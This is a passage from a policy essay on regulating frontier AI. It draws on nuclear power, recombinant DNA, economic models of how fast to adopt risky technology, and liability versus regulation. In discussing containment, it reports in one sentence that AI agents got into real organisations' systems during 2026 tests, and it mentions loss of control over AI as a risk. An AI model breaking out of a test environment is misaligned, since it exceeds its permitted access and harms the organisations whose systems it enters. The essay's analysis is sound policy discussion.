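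Nuclear power shows how large the risks of delay can be. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the law professor Edward Parson (2016) cites a projection that the Chernobyl disaster will eventually cause about 4,000 deaths from cancer. Pollution from American coal plants caused an estimated 13,200 deaths in 2010. He calculates that the United States could have replaced its coal plants with Soviet-style reactors, suffered three Chernobyls a year and still saved lives. This result depends on the projection. With an earlier United Nations estimate of 10,000 deaths, two such accidents a year would have killed more people than coal pollution. The calculation also leaves out the land abandoned after the disaster. But American reactors have been so much safer than Chernobyl that these details hardly affect how they compare with coal.

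Winter and Bullock think that rules which made nuclear power uncompetitive have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths through air pollution. Some of those rules must have been excessive, but others helped produce the good safety record that now makes the rules look excessive. It is hard to tell from the record alone which rules were needed.

Wildavsky (1979) kept to his view after the accident at Three Mile Island. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written within days of the accident, he replied that accidents show that risk is part of life. This was a fair defence in that case, because the public was exposed to so little radiation that Parson puts the projected deaths at zero, and engineers elsewhere could study what had failed.

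Wildavsky had already accepted a limit to the argument for trial and error. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) say that when a situation is so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, people have to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. Trial and error works when the trial is small, the error is visible, and enough people survive to use the lesson. Most uses of AI meet these conditions, but giving millions of people access on the same day to a model that can help design a pathogen does not. A developer can make such a release more like a small trial by starting with a small group of testers, although this helps only if the weights stay secret.

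### The regulator and the steam engine

The OECD's *The PP and innovation* describes a hypothetical modern regulator deciding whether to approve the first steam engine for a railway or textile mill. With today's science, the regulator could foresee global warming and might well refuse. The refusal would also prevent industrialisation, which freed much of humanity from scarcity and contributed to political freedom in many countries. Someone in the early 1800s could not have listed these outcomes, let alone given them probabilities.

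The OECD proposes alternatives to a yes-or-no decision. The regulator could authorise the engine subject to periodic reviews of its effects on health and the environment, or start with small pilots. It would then have to change the rules as evidence came in.

Periodic review is better than a ban or unconditional approval, but the history of fossil fuels suggests that it is not enough. Parson points out that scientists have known the basic mechanism of global warming for more than a century. By the time governments took it seriously, whole economies depended on coal and oil, and people with an interest in those fuels resisted controls. A regulator who had reviewed the steam engine every ten years might have known in 1990 which controls were needed but been unable to impose them.

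### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government could control a new technology fairly easily but doesn't yet know which controls to impose. By the time widespread use reveals the technology's harms, companies and customers depend on it and will fight changes to it.

Parson thinks the dilemma is real but that rich democracies have often found ways around it. Sometimes a new technology does harm in a familiar way. An engineer can predict much of the pollution from a new engine from what it burns, since even a revolutionary invention "does not disrupt the periodic table". In other cases, such as reactors and airliners, knowledge is poor but control is strong, because a limited number of competent organisations run the equipment, nearly everyone agrees that it needs strict rules, and engineers can build in several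 layers of protection.

Some AI risks work through familiar mechanisms. For example, a government can screen orders for synthetic DNA without understanding chatbots. Loss of control over an AI system has no familiar mechanism.

Parson puts AI among the "weakly defined" technologies, which he considers the hardest cases. The term "AI" covers many different activities, so debates about it become polarised and laws cover harmless activities while missing dangerous ones. The compute thresholds in American AI laws already have this fault.

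For hard cases, Parson recommends taking more speculative risks seriously, as long as analysts discuss their uncertainty openly. Governments would sometimes have to impose controls before they knew exactly which ones were right, and give expert agencies the power to tighten or loosen them. Parson admits that this would shift some authority from elected politicians to experts, but he thinks the alternative may be worse. When he wrote, basic gene-editing kits already cost about $200, and once thousands of hobbyists own a dangerous tool, a government can do little about it.

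### What happened with recombinant DNA

Biology provides the best-known example of early control. In the early 1970s, scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms and insert it into bacteria. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments.

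The following February, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger. The precautions for riskier experiments included sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They also advised against a few experiments for the time being.

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on this advice, with four levels of physical containment. A university that ignored them could lose its funding. To test the original fears, researchers then put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria, which passed on infection far less readily than the virus itself. Other work indicated that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could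 not easily become an epidemic germ. The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1979, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments or moved them to the lowest level of containment.

Parson counts this as a success but allows that it may have been luck. Scientists knew so little when the research resumed in 1976 that their risk assessment may have been closer to a ritual. The later experiments partly resolve this doubt, because they gave the NIH good reason to relax its rules, but nobody had those results when the work restarted.

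Several conditions made the process possible:

- **Control over money.** Public agencies paid for most of the research, and Parson stresses how much influence this gave them, even over scientists they did not fund.
- **A small community.** The researchers knew one another and could discuss the risks in technical detail.
- **Low commercial stakes.** The biotechnology industry barely existed, so a delay of a year or two cost little.
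- **Fears that people could test.** A sealed laboratory and some mice were enough to check an important part of the danger.

Frontier AI also has a small community, in that only a few companies train the largest models. Those companies are rivals, some in different countries, and private investors and customers fund their work. A government cannot stop them by withholding a grant, so it would need a law or their consent. The NIH guidelines did not bind private companies, but early biotechnology firms largely followed them voluntarily. AI companies have far more revenue to lose by voluntarily following similar guidelines.

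Testing is more promising but also harder than it was in biology. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated network makes it fairly safe to check whether a model can carry out an attack. But a reassuring result for one AI model is of little use in judging a stronger model released six months later, whereas results for the laboratory strain of *E. coli* remained useful because the strain stayed much the same from year to year. Containment is also less dependable, since AI agents got into real organisations' systems during tests in 2026.

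Asilomar also dealt with accidents and set aside deliberate misuse, which is one of the main concerns of the AI laws. The procedure is still worth copying because the NIH tied its limits to specific fears, researchers tested those fears with experiments, and the agency had the authority to relax the rules when the results were good.

### Building the capacity to regulate

Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to regulate AI without imposing many rules yet. Their "radical optionality" rests on four assumptions. AI as important as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or which rules would suit it. Governments will inevitably have to oversee a technology with such military importance. A competent regulator takes years to build, so governments have to start before the danger is obvious.

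Winter and Bullock recommend reports to government, public disclosure, audits, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models and better security for model weights. Agencies would hire more specialists and could update legal definitions without a new law. Most of these measures would burden developers very little. By their account, a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to email a federal office every few months. The largest cost would fall on taxpayers. Britain's AI Security Institute already gets roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and they consider even that far too little.

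The "radical" part is that they would spend almost unlimited public money. They argue that even a 5 percent chance of improving such an important transition would justify a measure. This argument is too broad, because it would also justify heavy restrictions on developers, which they oppose, if those restrictions had a small chance of helping. The modest version of the proposal doesn't need this argument, because testing laboratories and specialist staff are cheap compared with the industry they would oversee.

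Libertarians worry instead that a government with the power to regulate may start to imagine problems that require it. In a shorter article, Bullock (2026) says he cannot rule this out, but he expects companies to prefer a competent regulator if the public suddenly demands action. Their essay adds that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that powers to collect information are hard to abuse.

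Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use them to punish companies it dislikes. They cite the dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic as a warning. This omission leaves a gap in their plan, because Sunstein's option is valuable only if the regulator can exercise it. An agency with excellent staff but no legal authority could discover that a model was dangerous and then only ask the developer to hold it back. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, its suspension power would provide part of the missing authority.

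A legislature could reduce the danger of abuse by deciding in advance when an agency may act. Winter and Bullock suggest "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a stated condition occurs. For example, a law could limit access to a model once independent testers found that it could take over a well-defended network without help. The company would know the rule beforehand, and officials could not invent a reason to use it against a political opponent. Legislators would still have to choose the condition before they fully understood the danger, so the agency would need the power to tighten or loosen it.

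## How fast to adopt a growth technology that could cause a disaster

An agency that can tighten or loosen its rules also has to decide how quickly to loosen them. Economists have modelled this choice for AI since 2023, and their advice ranges from waiting decades to speeding up. They disagree mostly because their models differ in a few assumptions, including how people discover harms and whether life without the technology is safe.

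### A model of waiting to learn

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy with many sectors, such as banking, farming and education. Each sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. The harms they have in mind include disinformation, mass unemployment, cyberattacks and worse.

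If a disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, and some cannot switch back to the old one. For example, schools might be unable to remove chatbots even after it becomes clear that students are learning less. The damage is proportional to the technology's productivity, because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it.

Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it is equally likely to arrive in any year, so each quiet year is mild evidence that none is coming. Suppose the initial probability that one is coming is 20 percent, and that if so, it would take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 quiet years the probability falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 to about 3 percent.

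A planner who wants the most output, after subtracting damage, should let a sector use the new technology when

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- Qₒ and Qₙ are the current productivity of the old and new technologies.
- gₒ and gₙ are their yearly growth rates.
- α is how well the new technology suits the sector, so the sector produces αQₙ with it.
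- μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming.
- λ is the yearly chance that it arrives, if it is coming.
- η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back.
- δ is the size of the damage, so a sector using the new technology loses δQₙ a year after a disaster.
- ρ is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the planner reduces the value of future output.

The left side is this year's gain from switching. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck, which is the yearly chance of getting stuck (μλη) multiplied by the size of the loss. That loss is the output the sector would have had if it had gone back to the old technology, plus the amount by which the damage exceeds its output with the new one. Dividing by ρ − g turns a yearly amount that grows forever into a present value. The condition applies when the damage is at least as large as the sector's output and the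 discount rate is higher than both growth rates.

### An example in which the decision flips

Suppose a sector produces $100 billion a year with the old technology and would produce $120 billion with the new one. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 3 percent, and the discount rate is 4 percent. A disaster would do damage worth twice the sector's output. If a disaster is coming, it has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, and the sector has a 50 percent chance of getting stuck.

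Switching gains $20 billion this year. A sector that gets stuck gives up old-technology output with a present value of $5 trillion ($100 billion divided by 0.02). It also suffers a net loss of $120 billion a year, with a present value of $12 trillion ($120 billion divided by 0.01). The total cost is $17 trillion, and the yearly chance of paying it is the probability of a disaster times 0.05 times 0.5. The expected loss is therefore $425 billion times the probability of a disaster:

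| Probability that a disaster is coming | Expected loss this year | Gain this year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $85 billion | $20 billion | Wait |
| 10% | $42.5 billion | $20 billion | Wait |
| 5% | $21.3 billion | $20 billion | Wait |
| 4% | $17 billion | $20 billion | Adopt |
| 1% | $4.3 billion | $20 billion | Adopt |

A sector should adopt the technology immediately only if the probability of a disaster is below 4.7 percent. If the probability starts at 20 percent and no disaster happens, the sector should adopt after about 18 years. The probability is still around 9 percent by then, but the gain from switching has grown. A sector that waits gives up only the extra output of those years, while one that adopts too early may suffer permanent damage, so waiting to learn is valuable even for a planner who is not averse to risk.

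### Gradual adoption and the effect of faster growth

The technology could do more damage in some sectors than in others. The safest sectors should adopt it first, and more dangerous ones should follow as years without a disaster make one seem less likely. Adoption across the economy is therefore gradual, usually slow at first and then faster.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that when the potential damage is large, faster growth eventually becomes a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, though one might expect the reverse. The damage grows along with the technology's capabilities. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay gives up little by comparison. In the example above, if the new technology improved by 3.5 percent a year instead of 3 percent, the decision would change at 2.8 percent and the sector would wait about 23 years instead of 18.

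Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with potential damage between one and five times a sector's output. They assume that the probability of disaster is initially 20 percent and that the old and new technologies are initially equally productive. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. Full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent.

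Faster growth, however, delays adoption only in the most dangerous sectors. With these numbers, the safest sectors would adopt after about 9 years in the fast case and 18 in the slow one, because faster growth makes the new technology clearly better sooner. In the slow case, about half of the economy would still be using the old technology after 35 years, and that half would switch within roughly the next eight.

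A slightly different discount rate would considerably change the figure of almost 60 years. At the 4 percent rate used, damage that grows at 3.8 percent a year has a present value of 500 times the first year's damage, compared with about 71 times if it grows at 2.6 percent. If the damage in a sector is smaller than its output, faster growth calls for more adoption rather than less. The model therefore gives a good reason for caution with dangerous uses, but little reason to delay translation software.

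### Why firms adopt too early

A firm uses the same rule as the planner but counts only the damage it expects to pay for itself. Suppose the firms in the example would bear damage worth 1.2 times their output, and other people would bear the rest. The firms would then adopt the technology at any probability of disaster below 10.8 percent, although society would be better off if they waited until it was below 4.7 percent.

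A tax on using the new technology could correct this if it equalled the expected damage the firms ignore. At a disaster probability of 10 percent, the tax in the example would be $24 billion a year. The right tax rises as the technology becomes more capable and falls as years pass without a disaster.

Ideally, each sector would have its own tax, but a government may not know enough to set them. A single tax can slow adoption in every sector without changing which sectors firms choose to adopt in first, and those may be the wrong ones. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A government could instead ban the new technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leave the others free to choose. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, in their model, some rule of this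 kind is always better than no regulation, and they see this result as support for the EU's practice of classifying AI systems by use.

The proof depends on damage occurring only in sectors that use the technology. A criminal with an AI hacking tool can attack a hospital that has never adopted AI, so a ban on AI in hospitals would not protect it. Limits on AI use in particular sectors are better suited to harms that come from a firm's own use of AI, such as bad medical advice or unfair hiring.

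### Harms that people discover only through use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, even if nobody adopts the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only by using AI. In his model, the more widely people adopt AI in the first of two periods, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second.

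Suppose AI brings a benefit b in each period and does damage d if it is harmful, which has probability μ. The planner gives the second period a weight w. If people can stop using AI once they find out that it is harmful, full adoption in the first period is worthwhile when

b − μd + w(1 − μ)b > 0

The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The last is the benefit of continuing in the second period if AI turns out to be safe. With b = 10, d = 100 and w = 0.9, a planner who cannot learn should adopt only if the probability of harm is below 10 percent. Learning by doing raises that limit to about 17 percent. At a probability of 15 percent, the planner expects to lose 5 in the first period and gain 7.65 in the second.

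If nobody can reverse adoption, the limit in this example falls to just under 12 percent. Near that limit, the planner should start with a trial at about two fifths of full scale, which reduces the damage if AI proves harmful. Someone who was optimistic about AI should adopt it more cautiously than they would if no learning were possible, because they might make a mistake they can't reverse.

Much of the difference therefore comes from the assumption about learning. Society can wait for evidence if it arrives with time, but if evidence comes only from using the technology, society learns nothing by waiting, and a planner may accept an expected loss to get the evidence. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn about misuse, and leave experiments in a few sectors to future work.

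Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when a product behaves much the same in the laboratory as outside it, as medicines and building materials often do. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A chatbot might make exams harder to mark and discourage students at first, but help them later by giving each one personal tuition. A short test would miss the later benefit.

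Like any trial and error, learning by doing in Gans's model assumes that society survives the first period and can use what it learned. That assumption is reasonable for chatbots in schools but not for AI that could help someone engineer a pandemic. Testers can also study some dangerous abilities without releasing a model, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with its simulated network. It makes sense to delay release to check for harms that such tests can detect, and to learn about visible, limited harms from ordinary use.

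Finding a harm also helps only if people can act on it. Gans suggests investing in cybersecurity and tools against misinformation, which would reduce the damage and the need to learn about it through use. He would also fund alternative ways of building AI so that people have something to switch to. He cites research showing that military needs shaped the choice of nuclear power technology, and that the designs passed over might have been safer and more efficient.

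### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), unlike these two models, deals specifically with extinction. Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent in the United States over the past 150 years, but there is a constant yearly risk that it kills everyone.

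Jones values a year of life for an average American at about $250,000, or roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. If the yearly extinction risk is 1 percent, the expected loss from using AI for another year is 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of one year's. The gain is 10 percent, so people should continue. If the risk is 2 percent, the expected loss is 12 percent and they should stop at once. The loss equals the gain at a risk of about 1.7 percent.

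If they continue, they become richer, and a year of life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption. When to stop depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as they get richer, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter if it is 2, and an eighth if it is 3.

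If the yearly risk is 1 percent and γ is 1, people should use AI for 40 years. They would become 55 times richer if they survived, but the total risk of extinction would be about one in three. If γ is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57 percent richer and the total risk has reached 4 percent. If γ is 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, when the total risk has reached 2 percent.

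In a second model, AI poses a one-time extinction risk at the start, and growth without AI is still 2 percent. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking. He also considers an extreme case in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite, and a case in which AI's medical benefits halve the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
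|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how much a person can benefit from consumption. Even infinite consumption is then only slightly better than rapid growth, so it doesn't justify a large risk of extinction. When γ is exactly 1, there is no limit, so people should accept any risk short of certain death in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this result unappealing, and it is a good reason to prefer his more cautious figures.

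Longer lives change the answer because they offset the risk of death directly. This is the strongest argument for speed in Jones's work, but it assumes that people can't get the medical advances more safely. If five years of safety research would halve the extinction risk, taking the full risk now would be hard to justify. Jones leaves this choice out of his calculations and says it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further. An extension of his model on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, allows for a pause to work on safety and for growth without advanced AI. If the economy can grow in other ways, the case for accepting high risks is weaker.

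Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is much worse because it also prevents future generations from existing. In his second model, the effect of giving more weight to the future, by lowering the discount rate, depends on AI's medical benefits. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical benefit, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate falls. If AI also doubles life expectancy, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 percent, because future generations would live longer too.

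### How much to spend on reducing the risk

A government could also develop AI and pay to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that, at this value, removing a 1 percent risk of death would be worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, this is roughly 5 percent of GDP a year, before allowing for how well the spending works.

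Jones's main calculation starts with a 1 percent extinction risk at the end of ten years. He assumes that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending one year's entire GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy would then be to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. This counts only people alive today. If he also counts one future generation as large as the present one, the best spending level rises to 29.5 percent of GDP.

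He then runs the calculation ten million times with different assumptions, including an extinction risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. On average, the best amount to spend is 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the runs it is zero. Spending isn't worthwhile if the risk is very small or if money does little to reduce it. With his other assumptions unchanged, a risk of 0.1 percent is too small to justify any spending. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner 2025, revised April 2026) concludes that even low-probability catastrophes justify substantial investment in AI safety, but that depends heavily on how low the probability is and how well the research works.

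Jones compares his figures with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. The comparison makes large spending seem less absurd, but Jones admits there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. His averages also depend on the ranges he chose. No government has spent close to 8 percent of GDP on AI safety, so nobody knows what it would achieve, and there may not be enough capable researchers to use the money well. Jones makes a more convincing case for spending much more than governments do now than for any particular budget. He says in an article by Gilson (2026) that he cannot give an exact figure.

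### When standing still is also dangerous

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model and in Jones's, people who avoid the new technology avoid its risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that the world already contains dangerous technologies. If people stopped inventing today, the world would still have nuclear weapons, and even a small yearly risk of catastrophe becomes a near certainty if it continues long enough.

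A "state risk" is a risk that depends on the technology people have at the time. Suppose the world faces a 0.2 percent yearly risk of catastrophe until better technology makes it safe. If that takes 50 years, the total risk is about 9.5 percent. If technology develops twice as fast, it takes 25 years and the total risk is about 4.9 percent. Faster progress through the same stages of technology therefore reduces the total risk, even if it brings some dangers sooner.

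The argument works only if the world eventually becomes safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect this: as people become richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they will give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk could then rise and later fall, which they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve" after a curve economists use for inequality and pollution. This requires the value of extra consumption to fall quickly enough, the same condition that makes Jones's results favor caution.

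Aschenbrenner made an early version of this argument in a 2020 paper. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad objected that the paper assumed consumption drives the risk, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from new technology. The 2024 version largely answers this objection by making the risk depend directly on technology. It still assumes that governments respond sensibly, which is doubtful given the competition among AI companies and countries.

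Trammell and Aschenbrenner use "transition risk" for the risk that comes from inventing things rather than from having them. If each of ten experiments has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, doing them in five years instead of ten doesn't change the total risk, but never doing them removes it. If haste makes each experiment more dangerous, faster growth increases the total. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) explain that the safest growth rate may then be limited but is still above zero as long as there is any state risk, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). They conclude in that version that the safest rate "may easily be high".

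This changes the question asked by Jones and by Acemoglu and Lensman, because doing without a new technology is no longer safe. But it does not show that AI companies should speed up. The 2024 argument about state risk concerns faster progress in every technology that affects the risk, including protective ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures improve at a fixed pace, and the chance of long-term survival falls from above zero to zero. An AI race in which laws and cyber defences improve no faster than before looks more like this example than like balanced progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that encouraging vaccines and discouraging technologies that make pathogens easier to engineer may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

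### The missing probability

Each of these calculations needs a probability of disaster or catastrophe, which has to come from outside the models. Jones describes the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent in his first paper as "completely made up". Acemoglu and Lensman take a median estimate of about 10 percent for existential risk from a survey of AI experts and double it to include lesser harms. In his 2025 paper, Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, but he uses 1 percent to be conservative.

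These surveys record opinions about an event that has never happened, so nobody can check which experts are well calibrated. Jones partly avoids this problem in his second model by calculating a cutoff for the risk, so people only need to decide whether the risk is above or below it. But the cutoff also depends on assumptions. With γ equal to 2 and 10 percent growth, a 10 percent risk is far too high if AI only makes people richer, but well worth taking if AI also doubles their life expectancy.

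The models also depend on estimates of how much damage a disaster would do, how quickly people would learn about it and how well safety spending works. Influencing some of these is easier than measuring the probability of disaster. In the example of the $100 billion sector, the sector should wait if that probability is 20 percent. But if it kept its old systems ready and could switch back nine times out of ten, instead of half the time, its expected loss would fall from $85 billion to $17 billion, and it should adopt now. A government could encourage this by requiring hospitals and banks to keep backup systems that work without AI. Switching back is impossible after an extinction, so for that risk the decision still depends on a probability that nobody can measure.

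## Why liability after the fact is not enough by itself

A company that has to pay for any harm it causes has its own reason to study the risk and take precautions, so liability seems to avoid the need for an official estimate of the probability of disaster. This works for many harms, but it fails when the damage exceeds what the company can pay or when nobody can prove who caused it.

### Four considerations

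The Harvard economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and safety regulation:

- whether the authority or the private parties know more about the risk
- whether the party that causes the harm could pay for all of it
- whether anyone would sue
- how much each system costs to run

Shavell argues that societies have been broadly sensible to leave typical accidents mainly to liability and to directly regulate activities that seriously threaten health or the environment.

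One argument for liability is that a frontier AI developer knows far more than any agency about how it trained a model and what the model did in tests. An official writing detailed safety rules could easily get them wrong, whereas a company that expects to pay for accidents can choose the cheapest effective precaution. But developers, like agencies, don't know the probability of a rare disaster. A government may also know more than developers about some dangers, such as which steps in building a weapon are hardest, because that information is often secret.

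Whether anyone would sue depends on the harm. AI companies already face lawsuits over copyright and over chatbots that allegedly harmed users, and the plaintiffs usually know whose product was involved. If a terrorist used a model to help design a pathogen, investigators might never find out which model he used, or that he used one at all. Kolt is also concerned about systems that could subtly manipulate the values of millions of people, hardly any of whom could show a loss worth suing over.

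For everyday uses of AI, liability is cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts deal only with the cases people bring, while an agency would have to inspect millions of businesses. This argument is weaker for frontier developers, because there are only a few of them to inspect. Large claims can also take decades to resolve. The last litigation over the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island ended in 2003, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

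### The firm that cannot pay

The remaining consideration, ability to pay, matters most for catastrophic risk. Suppose a firm has assets of $100 billion, and its product has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of doing $1 trillion of harm. The firm could remove this risk with a precaution that costs $300 million a year.

| | Society | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $1 trillion | $100 billion |
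| Expected loss per year | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Yearly cost of the precaution | $300 million | $300 million |
| Net result of taking the precaution | Gain of $700 million | Loss of $200 million |

The firm can lose only what it has, so it ignores nine tenths of the harm. It therefore rejects a $300 million precaution whose benefit to society is more than three times its cost. The firm would need assets of at least $300 billion before that precaution was worth buying. Economists call such a firm "judgment-proof", and a court can't solve the problem by ordering it to pay more. The firm also gains nothing from a precaution that would halve the damage from $1 trillion to $500 billion, because either amount would bankrupt it.

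The problem is worse for small developers. A company with $50 million in assets would ignore nearly all of a $1 billion loss, the threshold for catastrophic property damage in American AI laws.

The largest AI companies can reply that their owners have much more to lose than the assets a court could seize. An October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams cites a report that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion. If a disaster would wipe out that value, a 1-in-1,000 chance of one each year is an expected loss to the owners of $2 billion a year, easily enough to justify the precaution. This is a serious objection for harms of around $1 trillion. But the victims still couldn't collect $2 trillion, because most of that value is expected profit that the disaster would wipe out. The owners also couldn't lose more than $2 trillion, while a severe pandemic could cost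 far more.

### How nuclear law responded

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when it wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants. It passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 and has extended it several times, most recently until the end of 2065. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the system works today for large reactors:

- **One responsible party.** The reactor's owner takes on all liability to the public. After a severe release of radiation, it also gives up most of its legal defences, so victims don't have to prove whether the owner or a parts supplier was at fault.
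- **Compulsory insurance.** Each site must have $500 million of private cover. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025.
- **An industry pool.** If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all the large reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor.
- **A cap.** The industry's total liability for an accident is limited. If the damage is greater, Congress decides whether to provide more money.

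The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) puts the cap at $15.35 billion, based on 94 reactors. A 5 percent surcharge on the pool payments can raise it to about $16.1 billion. Owners pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the whole pool would take more than six years.

No accident has yet required money from the pool. Three Mile Island produced the most claims, and insurers paid about $71 million, including legal costs. They immediately gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and some families returned what they had not spent.

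The act therefore compensates people well after a moderate accident. It gives owners a weaker incentive to prevent one, because the owner at fault pays the pool no more per reactor than every other owner. Owners still have a strong incentive to avoid losing a reactor, but the government relies mainly on licences and inspections to keep reactors safe.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics say the liability cap is an unjustified subsidy that makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is. They can point to the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where damage to the public has exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. If a similar accident involving three reactors happened in the United States, liability would be capped at a combined $47.8 billion, leaving taxpayers or the victims to bear at least $42 billion.

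Supporters reply that the act guarantees compensation that ordinary lawsuits might provide slowly or not at all, and that it has cost taxpayers little so far. Experience abroad supports them, because unlimited liability lets victims claim more but doesn't ensure that operators can pay. Germany and Japan don't cap liability for nuclear power plants, but Germany requires operators to have only €2.5 billion in financial security, and Japan requires only ¥120 billion (under $1 billion). After Fukushima, the Japanese government had to provide financial help.

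The cap is still a subsidy, since someone else bears the risk above it. Its value depends on the probability of a very large accident. If the whole American industry had a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing $42 billion of damage above the cap, the subsidy would be worth $42 million a year, or less than $500,000 per reactor. If the probability were 100 times higher, the subsidy would be worth $4.2 billion a year.

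A similar pool for AI would have far fewer companies to share the cost. If five developers split the cost of a $1 trillion disaster equally, each would owe $200 billion. A pool could still be useful for harms of a few billion dollars, and it would give each developer a financial reason to object to a rival's recklessness.

### Proposals for AI

Under negligence law, a victim has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when experts disagree about what reasonable care means for a frontier model. Strict liability removes this question by making the developer pay for the harm however careful it was. It also gives the developer a reason to consider whether to release a model at all, instead of only following the industry's usual precautions.

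Strict liability is appealing when a developer's own agent breaks into someone's computers. It is harder to justify when a criminal misuses a model that millions of people use harmlessly, because the developer would pay for the damage the criminal does while collecting only a small part of the benefit to everyone else. Strict liability also would not persuade the firm with $100 billion to buy the precaution, since the firm in that example is already always held liable.

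The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages for near misses, in which an AI system does limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe. Suppose there are about 100 near misses for every $1 trillion disaster, so the firm in the example has one every ten years on average. If a court added $10 billion to the damages each time, the firm would expect to pay $1 billion a year, the full social cost of the risk. The firm can afford $10 billion, so it now has reason to buy the $300 million precaution, as long as the precaution also prevents near misses.

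This proposal is cleverer than the others because it makes the firm pay while it still can. But nobody knows how many near misses there are for each disaster. An award of $10 billion is right if there are 100, but if there are 1,000, the right award is $1 billion. American law is also an obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. For a $10 million harm, $10 billion would be 1,000 times the compensation. A company facing such awards would also have a strong reason to hide its near misses, especially if a plaintiff could use its incident reports in court.

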